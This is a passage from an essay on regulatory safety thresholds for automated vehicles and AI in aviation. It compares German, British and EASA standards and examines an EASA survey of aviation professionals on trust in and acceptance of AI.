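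Aviation has never fully understood its pilots, but it knows many of the ways they fail and guards against them with instruments, limits on working hours and a second pilot. The industry now asks for something quite similar with machines. A particular learned system could earn similar trust over time if its operators documented how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and stopped replacing it with substantially different versions.

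### Three official thresholds

In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving appointed by Germany's transport ministry adopted the principle of a "positive balance of risks". It said authorities should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. If they meet that condition, unavoidable remaining risks shouldn't block their introduction. The commission accepted general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but rejected weighing victims against one another in an unavoidable crash.

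Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. British traffic law uses a similar standard for human drivers and treats driving below it as an offence, so a car can't meet the test merely by being safer than a drunk driver.

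EASA's idea of a *net safety benefit*, by contrast, lets a benefit reduce the evidence an applicant has to produce. Certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of equipment failure, with no credit for the accidents the equipment would prevent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft AI guidance of June 2026 would let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum, and a special EASA board would decide whether to grant it.

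EASA's earlier certification memorandum, *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), sets out a policy of the same name for small aircraft and its conditions. EASA introduced the policy because the cost of proving compliance was keeping useful equipment out of light aircraft and small helicopters. Most European helicopter accidents involved small machines, and automatic stabilisation or better information for the pilot would have helped. Here a regulator itself makes the argument that assurance can lead to deaths.

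To qualify under the 2021 policy, equipment must be for a single-engine aeroplane in one of the lighter classes or for a small helicopter outside the more demanding Category A. It must address a danger that EASA has identified in its annual safety review or the European safety plan. It must also leave the aircraft's permitted uses unchanged, so an applicant can't use the credit to get an aircraft limited to visual flight approved for instrument flight.

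The applicant still has to analyse every failure in the normal way. The credit only reduces the rigour of development by one level, for example from B to C. The severity rating of a failure and how rare it must be stay the same. EASA will not accept level D for catastrophic failures and may add conditions where level D equipment guards against hazardous ones. It also warns against counting the same benefit twice, since a drop to level D might allow simpler methods of showing compliance. EASA admits that judging the benefit is "somewhat subjective", which is why a board decides each case and can refuse.

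A reduction of one level could matter a lot for learned components. EASA will at first accept none at levels A or B, so moving from B to C could open a route to approval, though a difficult one. The 2021 conditions do not automatically apply to the new proposal, which is still a draft. The proposal must also be consistent with EASA's statement to Asia-Pacific authorities in September that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The two are compatible if the expectation concerns accidents as a whole, but that depends on the board being right about accidents that have yet to be prevented.

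The three thresholds give different answers for the system that prevents 60 accidents and causes 15.

| Threshold | What counts | The system with 60 prevented and 15 caused |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: positive risk balance | Less harm than human drivers cause | Meets it on the total |
| Britain: careful and competent driver | As safe as a good driver, and safer roads overall | Makes roads safer, but could still be less safe than a good driver |
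| EASA: net safety benefit | A clear operational benefit, within fixed limits | Might earn one step less rigour; limits on failure stay |

None of them directly forbids making pedestrians worse off. A regulator who wanted to prevent that would have to examine each group's risk separately.

### What public acceptance can justify

EASA has asked aviation professionals whether they would accept AI in their work. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports answers from 231 volunteers, collected over three weeks up to January 2024. EASA reached them through its AI community and online channels, so they do not represent the whole profession. About 81 percent were men, and 76 percent worked directly with AI.

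The respondents read eight hypothetical cases and rated each from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. In the survey, trust meant believing that something is "safe and reliable", and acceptance meant being able to agree with and approve of it. Average scores were 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust, all slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The cases raised quite different worries. Respondents were most at ease with a system that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which scored 4.88 across the three measures. They were least comfortable with one that takes over air traffic controllers' work and erodes their skills (3.62 for comfort). Acceptance averaged 4.27 for a system that could take over by itself and break off a landing. A system that monitored pilots' bodies to judge their workload scored 3.86 for trust, largely because of concerns about privacy and careers,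 so that score is weak evidence of whether people thought the system would work.

According to EASA's summary, two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, though the detailed results give 171 of 231, or 74 percent. Both figures make respondents seem more opposed than they were, because each person had eight chances to object. If everyone had a 15 percent chance of rejecting each case, independently of the other cases, about 73 percent would reject at least one. Respondents agreed much more about new regulation, which at least 80 percent wanted in every case where the survey asked about it.

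EASA is also preparing a survey of the public, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, a Romanian news report. The survey will cover five uses, including automatic drone landings and aircraft that taxi by themselves. EASA says the results will not decide whether a system may fly, and that even a popular system must pass every technical test.

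That division is right because an opinion poll cannot measure a failure rate. Trusting a machine does not make passengers safer, and it may make them less likely to notice when something goes wrong. Distrust doesn't show that a machine is dangerous either. If people reject a car that would halve their chance of dying, more of them will die, as Kalra feared.

Public agreement matters for questions that engineers cannot settle, such as whether pedestrians should accept more risk so that car occupants can have less. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes a machine's ability to make a decision from its permission to make it. Better performance is evidence of ability, but permission has to come from people who can answer for the decision. They can give it responsibly only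 if they know how uncertain the performance figures are and who is likely to be hurt.
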